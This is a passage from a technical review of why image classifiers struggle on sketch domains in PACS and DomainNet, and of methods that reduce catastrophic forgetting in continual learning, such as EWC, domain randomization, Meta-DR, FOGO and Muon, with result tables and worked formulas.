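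| Same paper | Mixture of experts (GMoE) | 89.9% | 83.7% | 98.9% | 76.7% |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | ResNet-50, averaged weights | 85.9% | 81.3% | 97.1% | 81.8% |

Sketches are still usually the lowest-scoring PACS domain, but often by a small margin. In the three later runs of plain training, sketches scored anywhere from 5.2 points below cartoons to 1.1 points above. The cartoon score varies by 6.6 points between those runs, so the ranking depends partly on who ran the experiment. In the DomainBed results, sketches came last for eleven of thirteen methods, often by less than two points. The margin is larger for the mixture-of-experts networks, which score at least 6.8 points lower on sketches than on cartoons.

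The gap widens again when there are fewer training domains. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, trained on two PACS domains and tested on the other two. Plain training gave these scores:

| Trained on | Paintings | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings and cartoons | – | – | 99.3% | 74.2% |
| Paintings and photos | – | 74.9% | – | 69.8% |
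| Cartoons and photos | 92.5% | – | – | 74.4% |
| Paintings and sketches | – | 83.0% | 98.4% | – |
| Photos and sketches | 91.9% | 74.1% | – | – |
| Cartoons and sketches | 88.9% | – | 80.7% | – |

Accuracy was 70–74% on sketches and 74–83% on cartoons. Sketch accuracy was lowest when the training data had no cartoons, so cartoons seem to be the most useful training data for sketches. Photo accuracy was high after training on any pair that included paintings, but fell to 80.7% after training on cartoons and sketches. The paper reports no spread between runs, so differences of a few points could be noise. Its painting scores are also higher than those of ResNet-50 trained on three domains, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

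CLIP classifies an image by matching it to short texts such as "a photo of a dog". *SHED* (2026) tested it on Office-Home without further training, and it scored 68.0% on clip art but at least 82.7% on each of the other three domains. On PACS, the same paper found that CoOp, which learns text prompts from training images, was less accurate than unmodified CLIP.

Gains on sketches may also depend on the image encoder. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) compared its prompts with those of an earlier method, PromptStyler. On PACS sketches, the new prompts scored 0.9 points higher with a ResNet-50 encoder but 0.8 points lower with a vision transformer. On paintings, they scored about a point higher with both encoders.

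On DomainNet, sketches are of middling difficulty. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists scores for many methods, with each domain held out in turn. All eighteen methods with complete results scored higher on unseen sketches than on unseen paintings. CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across the training domains, reached 59.8% on photos, 59.2% on clip art, 50.1% on sketches, 46.6% on paintings, 19.7% on infographics and 13.4% on Quick Draw doodles. Every method scored lowest on doodles. Sketches may have done better here than on PACS because the training data for the sketch test included doodles and clip art.

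### Missing colour and texture

PACS sketches have no colour, little texture and a mostly blank background. The best-known explanation for why this matters is texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. In their tests, which used images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, networks tended to name the texture and people the shape.

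Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that reading. They point out that the added texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The test also forced a choice between two cues, so it measured which cue a network favoured, not how much it depended on either.

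Their own test removes one cue at a time from 800 photos in 16 classes. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained after each removal.

| Cue removed | Method | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Greyscale | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Texture | Smoothing that keeps edges | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
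| Global shape | Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when images lost their texture, and almost three quarters when their local shape was scrambled. A sketch lacks both colour and texture. If the effects of losing each simply multiplied, the network would keep about 73% of its accuracy (0.924 × 0.795). That 27% loss is large enough to account for much of the drop on sketches, even without a preference for texture over shape.

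Burgert and colleagues did not test sketches, and their smoothing keeps shading and filled areas, so the loss on sketches could be larger. Local shape probably matters too, because a drawing keeps an animal's outline but simplifies the details. An eye may become a dot and a hoof a short line. Modern training may help, since it more than doubled what the same architecture retained when local shape was removed.

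Methods that discourage reliance on style have helped little on their own. SagNet, which aims to reduce style bias, reached 80.0% on PACS sketches in the DomainBed results, compared with 79.3% for plain training. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation for plain training, which was 1.0 point.

Cheng and Li obtained a much larger gain by selecting features. They divided the features into segments and tested each segment in two ways. They replaced it with the same segment from another image to see whether correct predictions depend on it, and they kept it while replacing all the others to see whether it is enough for a correct prediction. They then retrained the classifier on the segments that passed both tests in every training domain.

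After training on paintings and photos, this method scored 84.5% on sketches, 14.7 points above plain training. If the result holds up, the network already had features that work for sketches, but the plain classifier gave too much weight to other features.

### What photo pretraining leaves out

ImageNet weights are trained almost entirely on photos, which may not push a network to learn features that work on drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models from scratch on controlled mixtures of images. They kept the training sets similar in size and measured accuracy on DomainNet sketches from a fixed group of classes.

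| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that never appear in the test | 36.9% |
| Natural images and all styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. Adding sketches of unrelated objects brought that to 70%, so a good part of the gap came from too little exposure to drawings in general. Closing the rest required drawings of the test classes. The pattern held for base datasets of 0.5 to 10 million images and for other image encoders.

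This fits the PACS results, where training on cartoons gave a higher sketch score than training on paintings and photos alone.

A photo-pretrained network contains more usable information than its final layer provides. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) started from a ResNet-50 that had no training on the PACS classes and scored 14.9% on average over the four held-out domains. They froze the backbone, trained small classifiers on features from several depths and combined their predictions. The average rose to 71.5%, even though a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

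### Thin lines and abstraction

Drawings leave out much of the object, and how much they leave out seems to matter more than the fact that they are drawings. DomainNet scores suggest this, with sketches near 50% and doodles near 13%. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) also found CLIP notably weak on doodles before any further training.

Kempf and colleagues' model reached 50.7% accuracy on doodles of classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% on doodles of classes it had seen in every other style. They first suspected that the captions caused this gap, because half of them named the style, which might have taught the model to group all doodles together. Training with captions that never named the style brought the final features of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the classes it had not seen as doodles fell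 to 0.7%.

Doodles differed from images in other styles inside the network. Their intermediate features were less similar, and they used fewer of the same neurons. The model had in effect learned a separate way to recognise doodles, which worked only for the classes it had seen as doodles. This suggests that an unseen domain is hard when its images share few parts with the training images, and that similar final features do not guarantee transfer.

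Line thickness alone can cause a large drop. Cheng and Li trained a plain classifier on four versions of MNIST digits (clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast) and tested it on altered copies:

| Test images | Plain training | Cheng and Li's method, top three segments |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened strokes | 90.7% | 94.7% |
| Rotated by 20 degrees | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| Thinned strokes | 38.4% | 75.8% |
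| Inverted brightness | 9.8% | 85.4% |

Swapping light and dark reduced the plain classifier's accuracy on the digits to chance, even though their shapes did not change. Some of the apparent difficulty with abstract drawings may therefore come from their thin dark lines on white, which are much easier to simulate in training than abstraction.

### Rare classes and look-alike animals

The scarcity of sketched houses and people can't explain much of the low score on unseen sketches, because the model isn't trained on sketches in that test and the two classes make up only 6% of the domain. The class mix could still lower the score if a model is biased toward the person class and labels some drawn animals as people.

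In domain-incremental learning, sketches are training data, so their class mix can do more harm. Kempf and colleagues found that adding sketches of only some DomainNet classes lowered accuracy on sketches of the rest from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected the model had learned to associate sketches only with the classes it had seen as sketches. Replacing those sketches with drawings of classes outside the test removed this shortcut and raised accuracy by 8.8 points. A PACS model could learn a milder version of the shortcut and rarely predict "house" for a sketch.

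Another possible reason is confusion between similar animals. Lu and Wang point out that people may confuse sketched dogs with sketched horses. When they flipped 25% of the training labels at random and trained on the other three domains, accuracy on unseen sketches was 63.3%, which is 16.0 points below the DomainBed figure for clean labels. The drops were smaller for cartoons (8.8 points), paintings (7.2) and photos (3.3), though the clean and noisy results come from separate runs. Sketches seem to give the classifier less evidence per image, so errors in what it learned matter more.

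Lu and Wang propose combining predictions from several depths of the network, which raised sketch accuracy from 63.3% to 70.4%, a bigger gain than on any other domain. Earlier layers apparently keep information about sketches that the final layer discards.

### Changing the training images

If models struggle with sketches because they have seen too few line drawings, training on generated ones might help. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested this on DomainNet by starting with 20 photos per class and using image generators to add pictures in the other styles, with prompts that named both the style and the class. Accuracy improved considerably on real clip art, paintings and sketches. It improved little on doodles, probably because the generators could not produce anything close to them.

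A generator can also learn style changes from the training domains. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained an image-translation network to convert pictures between the training styles, then trained the classifier to give the same answer before and after conversion. The method averaged 85.6% on PACS and scored nearly seven points higher than competing methods on sketches. Its average is close to that of plain ResNet-50 training in DomainBed, so the gain was specific to sketches and came with lower scores on other domains. Robey also selected settings on held-out domains, while the DomainBed results in the table above used validation images from the training domains.

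A simpler experiment can separate the explanations on PACS by testing the model on three altered copies of the test photos, one in greyscale, one with texture smoothed away and one reduced to an edge map. The objects and the class mix stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the missing cue. If the model does well on the first two and badly on the third, adding edge maps to the training images is worth trying. If it handles edge maps well but still fails on real sketches, the problem is more likely the way people simplify objects when they draw them, which an edge filter won't reproduce.

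### Training on sketches alone

Transfer from sketches is worse than transfer to them. Volpi and colleagues trained a model only on PACS sketches, with and without random changes to properties such as brightness, colour and contrast, and tested it on the other three domains.

| Trained on sketches only | Cartoons | Paintings | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random changes | 31.3 ± 3.0% | 24.4 ± 4.3% | 31.1 ± 4.3% |
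| Random changes | 48.3 ± 4.6% | 28.5 ± 7.7% | 36.8 ± 5.7% |

The random changes raised accuracy on cartoons by 17 points, but the gains on paintings and photos were no larger than the spread between runs. Models trained only on MNIST, another set of plain strokes on a plain background, behaved similarly. Their accuracy on house numbers from street photos was 23.5% without random changes and 40.4% with them. Neither sketches nor MNIST digits require a model to separate an object from a busy background, which may be why models trained on them do so poorly on other kinds of images.

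Training on a single domain is a severe test for any model, so these scores don't prove that sketches are a worse starting point than photos. A fair comparison would also require training the same network on photos alone and testing it on sketches. Adding one richer domain makes a large difference. In Cheng and Li's two-domain experiments, a model trained on sketches and paintings reached 98.4% on photos.

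When sketches come first in the training sequence, the model has to change a lot for the next domain, since it starts at only about 31% accuracy on cartoons. It can then forget sketches during the three remaining stages. When sketches come last, the model has already trained on the other three domains and probably starts at 70–80% on sketches, so it has less to learn. The risk is then that it forgets the other domains, especially with a fixed number of epochs, which gives sketches the most training steps.

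Starting accuracy is only a rough guide, though, as night scenes showed in the experiments of Kalb and Beyerer.

The domain that follows sketches may matter as much as their position in the training order. Since cartoons prepare a model for sketches better than paintings and photos do, a late cartoon stage might also preserve sketch accuracy better than a late photo stage. Comparing the order photos → sketches → paintings → cartoons with cartoons → paintings → sketches → photos would test this. If the first order keeps more sketch accuracy, even though two stages follow sketches instead of one, the content of the later stages matters more than their number.

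### Hard to reach or easy to forget

A model trained without sketches does badly on them, but sketches are not hard to learn. When Volpi and colleagues trained a model jointly on all the domains, it scored 93.6% on sketches, higher than on cartoons or paintings. The table shows this result alongside the ResNet-50 scores on unseen domains and the shortfall after naive fine-tuning on sketches, cartoons, paintings and photos, in that order.

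| Domain | Never seen in training | Joint training | Difference | Shortfall after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 79.3% | 93.6% | 14.3 | 20.6 |
| Cartoons | 80.8% | 90.7% | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Paintings | 84.7% | 88.4% | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| Photos | 97.2% | 98.8% | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The difference column estimates how much of a domain's accuracy depends on having trained on that domain. The model can learn almost everything it needs for photos from the other domains, so it has little photo-specific knowledge to forget. Forgetting could lower accuracy most on sketches. However, the two sets of scores may come from different networks, and the shortfalls still reflect both a domain's style and its position in the sequence.

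On sketches, the sequential model ended at 73.0%, below a ResNet-50 that had never trained on them. The comparison is unfair if Volpi and colleagues used a smaller network. The ResNet-50 was also trained on three domains mixed together, while the sequential model may have lost accuracy on cartoons as well as sketches.

A fairer control uses the same network and the same sequence but skips the sketch stage. Let u(j) be the final accuracy on domain j in a run that skips it. The share of the domain-specific gain that survives is then

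[a(n, j) − u(j)] / [a(j, j) − u(j)]

Suppose accuracy on sketches is 94% right after the sketch stage and 72% at the end of training, and a run without sketches reaches 65%. The model has kept (72 − 65) / (94 − 65), or 24%, of what the sketch stage added. The usual forgetting measure is the 22-point drop, which doesn't show that about three quarters of the gain was lost. The ratio is most useful for sketches and cartoons, because for photos the denominator may be only a point or two, which makes the ratio unstable.

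## Reducing forgetting without storing old images

Some methods reduce forgetting without keeping any old images. Each changes the loss, the training images, or the rule that turns gradients into weight changes in naive fine-tuning. On PACS, their gains range from almost nothing to nearly 13 points on sketches, and the most elaborate method is not clearly better than simpler ones.

### Penalizing changes to the weights

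The simplest change to the loss is a penalty that pulls each weight back towards its value after the previous domain. Write θ* for the weights at that point and L_new for the loss on the new domain. The L2 penalty gives

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the pull. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested it on MNIST digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. The network forgot the first task much less, but it could not learn the second one properly because the penalty held every weight equally tightly.

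They proposed EWC to hold tightly only the weights that matter:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which the method computes at the end of each stage:

Fᵢ = average over old images x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to class y. Fᵢ is large when a small change in weight i would change the model's predictions a lot. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ also approximates the second derivative of that loss, so the penalty roughly approximates the old loss with one parabola per weight. The old images are no longer needed after F is computed.

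A model with one weight, θ, illustrates what the penalty is meant to do. Suppose the old loss is θ²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the new loss is (θ − 1)²/2, with its minimum at 1. With λ = 1, training on the new loss plus the penalty ends at 1/(1 + F). If F equals the true curvature of the old loss, which is 1, training ends at 0.5, where joint training would also end. If F is wrongly estimated as 0.01, training ends at 0.99, almost as if there were no penalty.

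Raising λ to 100 corrects this weight, but a second weight whose F was correctly estimated as 1 would then end at 1/101, or about 0.01, and learn almost nothing new. Tuning λ can therefore compensate when F is underestimated by the same factor for every weight, but not when it is underestimated for only some weights.

### Why EWC adds little on PACS

Nguyen and colleagues found that, with Adam, EWC raised final average accuracy on PACS only from 83.3% to 83.9%. Volpi and colleagues found no significant gain from L2 or EWC unless they also randomized the training images. They note that such penalties generally work better when the model receives the task label at test time.

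The missing label cannot be the whole explanation, because the shuffled-digit tasks also kept the same ten classes and EWC worked well on them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that heavily shuffled tasks relied on largely separate weights in the early layers. In a pretrained network, sketches and photos probably share many weights, so limiting changes to the weights that matter for sketches also hinders learning from photos.

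Another likely reason is that the Fisher values become unreliable once the model is confident. Many implementations use the "empirical" Fisher, which squares the gradient for the true label only and skips the sum over classes. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true class. For that class's score, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, the two versions work out as follows:

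| Probability of the true class | Exact Fisher, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

An image that the model classifies with 99% confidence gets 1/900 as much weight as one classified with 70% confidence in the empirical version, and 1/21 as much in the exact version. The empirical estimate therefore depends mostly on the few images the model is unsure about. After 15 epochs on a few thousand PACS images, a pretrained network is probably confident about almost all of them.

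In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) identify these vanishing gradients as a main cause of EWC's poor results. They reverse the sign of every class score when computing F, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. This clearly beat standard EWC in class-incremental tests and in tuning vision-language models, but they did not test it on a change of domain.

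The implementation matters too. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing F on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. The exact version reached 84.9%, the same version computed from only 500 images 84.6%, and the empirical version 83.3%, compared with 69.5% without EWC. (The gain over no EWC is large partly because each task had its own output layer and the model knew which one to use.)

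Popular libraries take a further shortcut by adding up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. If two images have gradients of +1 and −1 for a weight, the sum is zero and the weight looks unimportant, even though the prediction for each image depends on it. On split MNIST, this version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did, so van de Ven warns against copying the best λ from another paper.

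Nguyen and colleagues used a default λ of 5,000 and estimated F from 1,024 images, about a third of the training sketches. According to *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, noise dominates the empirical Fisher when it is estimated from few samples. The study's signals were unusually variable, so the problem may be milder on PACS.

Logging the size of the penalty during training shows whether EWC is having any effect. The penalty is zero at the first step because the weights have not moved yet, so it only becomes informative a few hundred steps later. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports a penalty of about one ten-thousandth of the data loss when the Fisher information F came from a fully trained model. Computing F at the tenth epoch, while the gradients were still sizeable, fixed the problem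 in that case. On PACS, computing the exact Fisher on all the training images is a more principled first step and takes only a few minutes.

### Randomizing the training images

Domain randomization replaces each training image with a randomly altered copy that keeps its label. Volpi and colleagues built a set of transformations, each combining two basic changes at random strengths, and drew one at random for each image. They reasoned that training on a wider range of images makes the next domain less new to the model, so the weights have to change less to fit it.

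For PACS, the paper describes a set of image changes that affect only colour. Brightness, colour and contrast vary between 20% and 180% of their original level, and each colour channel is randomly shifted by up to 120 (out of 255). But the supplement assigns that set to the street scenes and lists other sets for PACS, which include greyscale and inverted colours. It is worth trying both the paper's and the supplement's versions when reproducing the result.

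Randomization raised final accuracy on sketches from 73.0% to 84.3%. Cartoons rose only from 71.4% to 75.0%, paintings from 78.3% to 80.7%, and photos stayed level. The table shows the randomized methods, all on the order sketches, cartoons, paintings, photos:

| Method | Sketches | Cartoons | Paintings | Photos | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 84.3% | 75.0% | 80.7% | 98.7% | 84.7% |
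| Randomization and L2 | 83.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% | 99.0% | 84.5% |
| Randomization and EWC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 80.9% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| Meta-DR | 85.7% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 98.5% | 85.4% |

The gain on sketches is nearly seven standard errors, so it is reliable for this domain order. The gain on cartoons is about two standard errors. Adding L2 or EWC on top changed the mean by at most 0.2 points.

Randomization closed about 55% of the gap to joint training on sketches but only 19% on cartoons. One explanation is that colour changes give sketches something they lack, such as a tinted or darker background, while a recoloured cartoon is still a cartoon. Another is that randomized photos in the last stage discourage the network from relying on colour, which sketches don't have. Comparing a run that randomizes only the first stage with one that randomizes only the later stages would show which explanation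 is right.

Some of the gain could come from learning sketches better initially rather than retaining them better, but probably not much, because joint training already reached 93.6% on sketches without randomization.

On digits, the effect varied a lot by domain. When MNIST came first, randomization barely changed its final accuracy (83.7% without, 83.4% with). When SVHN came first, randomization raised its final accuracy from 54.0% to 72.3%, and that of MNIST-M, the third domain, from 71.1% to 89.5%. The transformations have to resemble the changes in later domains, and recolouring white strokes on black does little to prepare a network for street photos.

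### Rehearsing the next domain with Meta-DR

Randomization changes what the network sees. Meta-DR, the full method of Volpi and colleagues, also simulates the damage that a new domain would do and trains the network to resist it. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of current images and one random transformation, T.
2. Take a simulated step on the transformed batch. With ĝ as the gradient of its loss and α as the size of the step, this gives temporary weights θ̂ = θ − αĝ.
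3. Draw a second batch and compute three losses on it: the ordinary loss at θ, the recall loss on the original images at θ̂, and the adaptation loss on the transformed images at θ̂.
4. Discard θ̂ and update the real weights θ using the gradient of the ordinary loss + β × recall loss + γ × adaptation loss.

The recall loss is high if learning the altered images has damaged performance on the originals. The adaptation loss is high if one step was not enough to learn the altered images. For small α, a first-order approximation shows what the recall loss rewards:

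L(θ − αĝ) ≈ L(θ) − α⟨g, ĝ⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss on the original images. The recall loss falls when the two gradients point the same way. With g = (1, 0.5) and ĝ = (−1, 1), the inner product is −0.5, so with α = 0.1 the recall loss is about 0.05 higher than the ordinary loss. Training therefore favours weights at which the original and altered images call for compatible changes, the opposite of the conflict that causes forgetting.

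The recall loss has to protect what the network learned from sketches before training moves on to photos, because it then uses photos instead of sketches. Accuracy on sketches benefits only if the sketch stage left the network in a state that later updates don't easily damage.

On PACS, Meta-DR scored 1.4 points higher than plain randomization on sketches, 0.4 higher on cartoons and 1.3 higher on paintings, but 0.2 lower on photos. The gain on sketches is about one standard error, so these five runs do not establish that Meta-DR beats randomization on PACS. The evidence is stronger on digits, where Meta-DR raised final accuracy on MNIST from 83.4% to 92.0% when MNIST was the first domain in the training sequence.

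The ablation, also on digits, separates the two extra losses:

| Extra losses | MNIST (1st) | MNIST-M (2nd) | SYN (3rd) | SVHN (4th) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 94.3% | 76.5% | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Adaptation only | 89.7% | 74.6% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Both | 92.0% | 75.1% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 88.6% |

The recall loss alone gave the same mean accuracy as the recall and adaptation losses together, but it scored higher on the first two domains and lower on the last two. The adaptation loss mainly shifts accuracy towards recent domains. The recall loss alone would be worth trying on PACS, where forgetting is the larger problem, but Volpi and colleagues did not test it there.

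Meta-DR stores nothing between domains, but each training step needs several times the compute of an ordinary one because the gradient in part 4 has to pass through the simulated update. The settings also need care. On digits, α was 0.1 and β and γ were both 1, while on street scenes α was 0.01 and β and γ were both 10. The PACS values are unpublished.

### Removing harmful directions from the update

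A third approach leaves the loss and the images alone and edits each weight update. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores a set S of gradient directions from earlier domains and removes them from every new gradient g:

g̃ = g − Σ over s in S of (⟨g, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

If the stored direction is s = (1, 0.5) and the photo gradient is g = (−1, 1), then ⟨g, s⟩ = −0.5 and ⟨s, s⟩ = 1.25, so the corrected gradient is g̃ = (−1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0.5) = (−0.6, 1.2), which is orthogonal to s. To a first approximation, a step along g̃ leaves the sketch loss unchanged. It makes 90% as much progress on photos as a step along g, since ⟨g̃, g⟩ = 1.8 and ⟨g, g⟩ = 2.

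The guarantee covers only small steps and only the stored directions. The old gradient changes as the weights move, so the stored directions may be out of date after hundreds of steps. They also take up a lot of storage, because each is as large as the network itself. For the ResNet-18 used on PACS, each direction takes about 43 MB, so 100 would take over 4 GB. Gradient projection memory (GPM) avoids this by storing, for each layer, a compact basis for the space that old tasks used.

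Whether projection helps depends on how the method chooses and applies its directions. Nguyen and colleagues built a control that stored compressed directions and removed them completely from its updates, as OGD does. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, its forgetting was 70.2 points, the same as with the Muon optimizer and no stored directions.

### How FOGO works

FOGO, the optimizer of Nguyen and colleagues, keeps a compressed record of past update directions. It builds on Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns in the momentum matrix but sets all their strengths to about 1. Patterns with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1 would then count equally, so a few strong ones can't dominate the update.

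FOGO processes each layer's update as follows, with the PACS settings given in brackets:

1. It keeps two momentum matrices, one that changes slowly (decay 0.95) and one that changes quickly (0.35), and equalizes the strengths in both.
2. It multiplies each row of both matrices by a fixed random matrix of +1s and −1s, which shortens the row to 128 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between rows.
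3. It rotates each slow row part of the way towards the matching fast row (30% of the angle).
4. It compares the result with a codebook, a small set of typical directions (64 for each stage of the backbone), and updates the codebook with a running average. Directions that keep recurring form stable entries, and one-off directions fade.
5. It removes the parts of the row that point against a codebook entry, and slightly weakens the parts that agree too strongly with one.
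6. It compares the row with entries frozen at the end of earlier domains (up to 21 per stage) and subtracts part of any component that overlaps with them.
7. It converts the correction back to full length and applies the corrected update to the weights.

Step 7 is necessary because a 128-number correction can't be added directly to a row of thousands of weights. Many full-length corrections would shorten to the same 128 numbers, so FOGO looks for a small one, δ, that comes close. With Π as the random matrix and Δz as the correction from steps 3 to 6, it minimizes

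½‖δ‖² + ρ‖Πᵀδ − Δz‖²

where ρ is a constant (1 on PACS). This has a closed-form solution, so each step is cheap.

Step 6 accounts for most of FOGO's reduction in forgetting of old domains. If a row is (0.6, 0.8), the frozen direction is (1, 0) with full weight, and the strength is 0.6, FOGO subtracts 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from the first entry and leaves (0.24, 0.8). It shrinks that entry whether the row points along the frozen direction or against it, so it can also block updates on photos that would have improved sketches. This may be one reason FOGO learned each new domain slightly less well than Muon.

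FOGO's compression is not exact. On CIFAR-10, the shortened rows preserved the sign of the angle between two directions about 89% of the time, and most errors occurred among nearly orthogonal pairs. FOGO also requires known domain boundaries, because it freezes its codebook entries when a domain ends. Its record takes 0.55 MB on PACS, compared with 85.3 MB for EWC.

### Reading the PACS comparison

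These are the results without replay, over three domain orders and two seeds each, with and without EWC:

| Optimizer | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting (points) | Accuracy with EWC | Forgetting with EWC | Training time, no EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 83.3 ± 1.7% | 15.5 ± 3.9 | 83.9 ± 4.3% | 13.9 ± 6.6 | 7.5 min |
| Muon | 87.8 ± 1.7% | 9.4 ± 3.1 | 88.6 ± 2.1% | 7.9 ± 2.7 | 8.2 min |
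| FOGO | 87.9 ± 2.9% | 6.8 ± 2.3 | 88.8 ± 3.0% | 6.3 ± 2.0 | 9.8 min |

FOGO beats Adam by 4.6 points of accuracy, but Muon alone beats Adam by 4.5 points and achieves about 70% of FOGO's reduction in forgetting. FOGO reduces forgetting by 2.7 points more than Muon, though the spreads of their forgetting scores overlap. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors if the six runs are treated as independent, which is generous with only three domain orders.

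It's also unclear how much of that gap comes from the record of past directions. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues ran FOGO without the record, keeping only its conventions for scaling updates and grouping layers. This version scored 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for Muon and 46.4% for full FOGO, so those conventions accounted for most of FOGO's gain over Muon. They didn't run this version on PACS, where the only ablation switched off step 5 and made little difference.

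With all three optimizers, EWC raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points and reduced forgetting by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The consistent direction suggests a small real effect, but none of the differences is large compared with the spreads.

### Whether Muon's gain carries over

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, offer an explanation for why Muon forgets less. When training changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the model's output on an old image changes by about ⟨ΔW, J⟩, where J is the gradient of that output with respect to the layer's weights. They prove that

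|⟨ΔW, J⟩| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖J‖_*

The first factor is the largest singular value of the update, and the second is the sum of the singular values of J. An update of overall size 1 has a largest singular value of 1 if it consists of a single pattern, but only 0.1 if it is spread evenly over 100. Muon spreads its updates over many patterns, which lowers the limit on the damage. In a CLIP model fine-tuned with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the strongest 10% of patterns caused 63.5% of the interference, compared with 29.0% under Muon. Changing only the optimizer improved results on every continual-learning benchmark tested.

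Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, found something similar when training small add-ons to a language model on four text-classification tasks. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised final accuracy from 75.8% to 81.2%, about the same as two methods designed to prevent forgetting (81.0% and 79.6%). The model learned each task equally well with both optimizers, so the whole gain came from less forgetting. Using Muon with the more restrictive of the two methods lowered that method's accuracy to 71.2%, because the model learned each task less well.

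Other results favor Adam or AdamW over Muon. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with new classes at each stage and a small replay memory, Muon ended at 26.6% accuracy and Adam at 38.5%. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that language models had a lower loss on their original text after fine-tuning with AdamW than with Muon (3.30 against 3.37–3.42 on one model, 3.81 against 4.10–4.11 on another).

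The optimizer used in pretraining may explain part of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same family of optimizer as pretraining. The standard ImageNet weights for ResNet-18 were trained with SGD, so SGD may be the most natural baseline, but the PACS comparison of Adam and Muon omits it.

Muon may also forget less than Adam on PACS because it takes smaller steps, which reduce forgetting by themselves. Sincari and colleagues use a rule under which Muon needs a learning rate √max(m, n) times Adam's to take comparable steps on an m × n matrix. For the largest layers of ResNet-18, that factor is about 68 if Muon treats them as 512 × 4,608 matrices. Nguyen and colleagues give a single learning rate for PACS, so Muon may have taken much smaller steps than Adam. The steps were large enough to learn, since Muon's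 best accuracy on each domain averaged about the same as Adam's, but Adam with a lower learning rate might have done as well.

Sincari and colleagues measured the updates in their experiments and found that Muon's were about as large as AdamW's or larger, which rules out this explanation for their results. It is easy to check this on PACS by logging how far the weights move during each stage and rerunning Adam at a third and a tenth of its learning rate.

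### What to try first

Domain randomization is the first thing to try on PACS. It adds almost no overhead and has the largest well-supported gain on sketches, although in only one domain order. Lowering the learning rate after the first domain comes next, because it adds no overhead and makes every later comparison fairer. Muon comes third, since it requires a small code change and adds about 9% to training time.

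Randomization and Muon each gained about 4.5 points over their own baselines, but under different protocols, and neither paper combined them. Using both may gain less than the sum of the two, because both make later training less disruptive. With the methods of Sincari and colleagues, adding a second safeguard did not improve accuracy on similar tasks.

EWC is worth adding only if its penalty is large enough to have a noticeable effect. Meta-DR and FOGO make sense if simpler methods leave enough forgetting to justify the extra compute and tuning.

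| Option | Cost on PACS | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Almost none | Accuracy on unaltered images of the current domain falls, or old domains gain nothing because the alterations don't resemble later styles |
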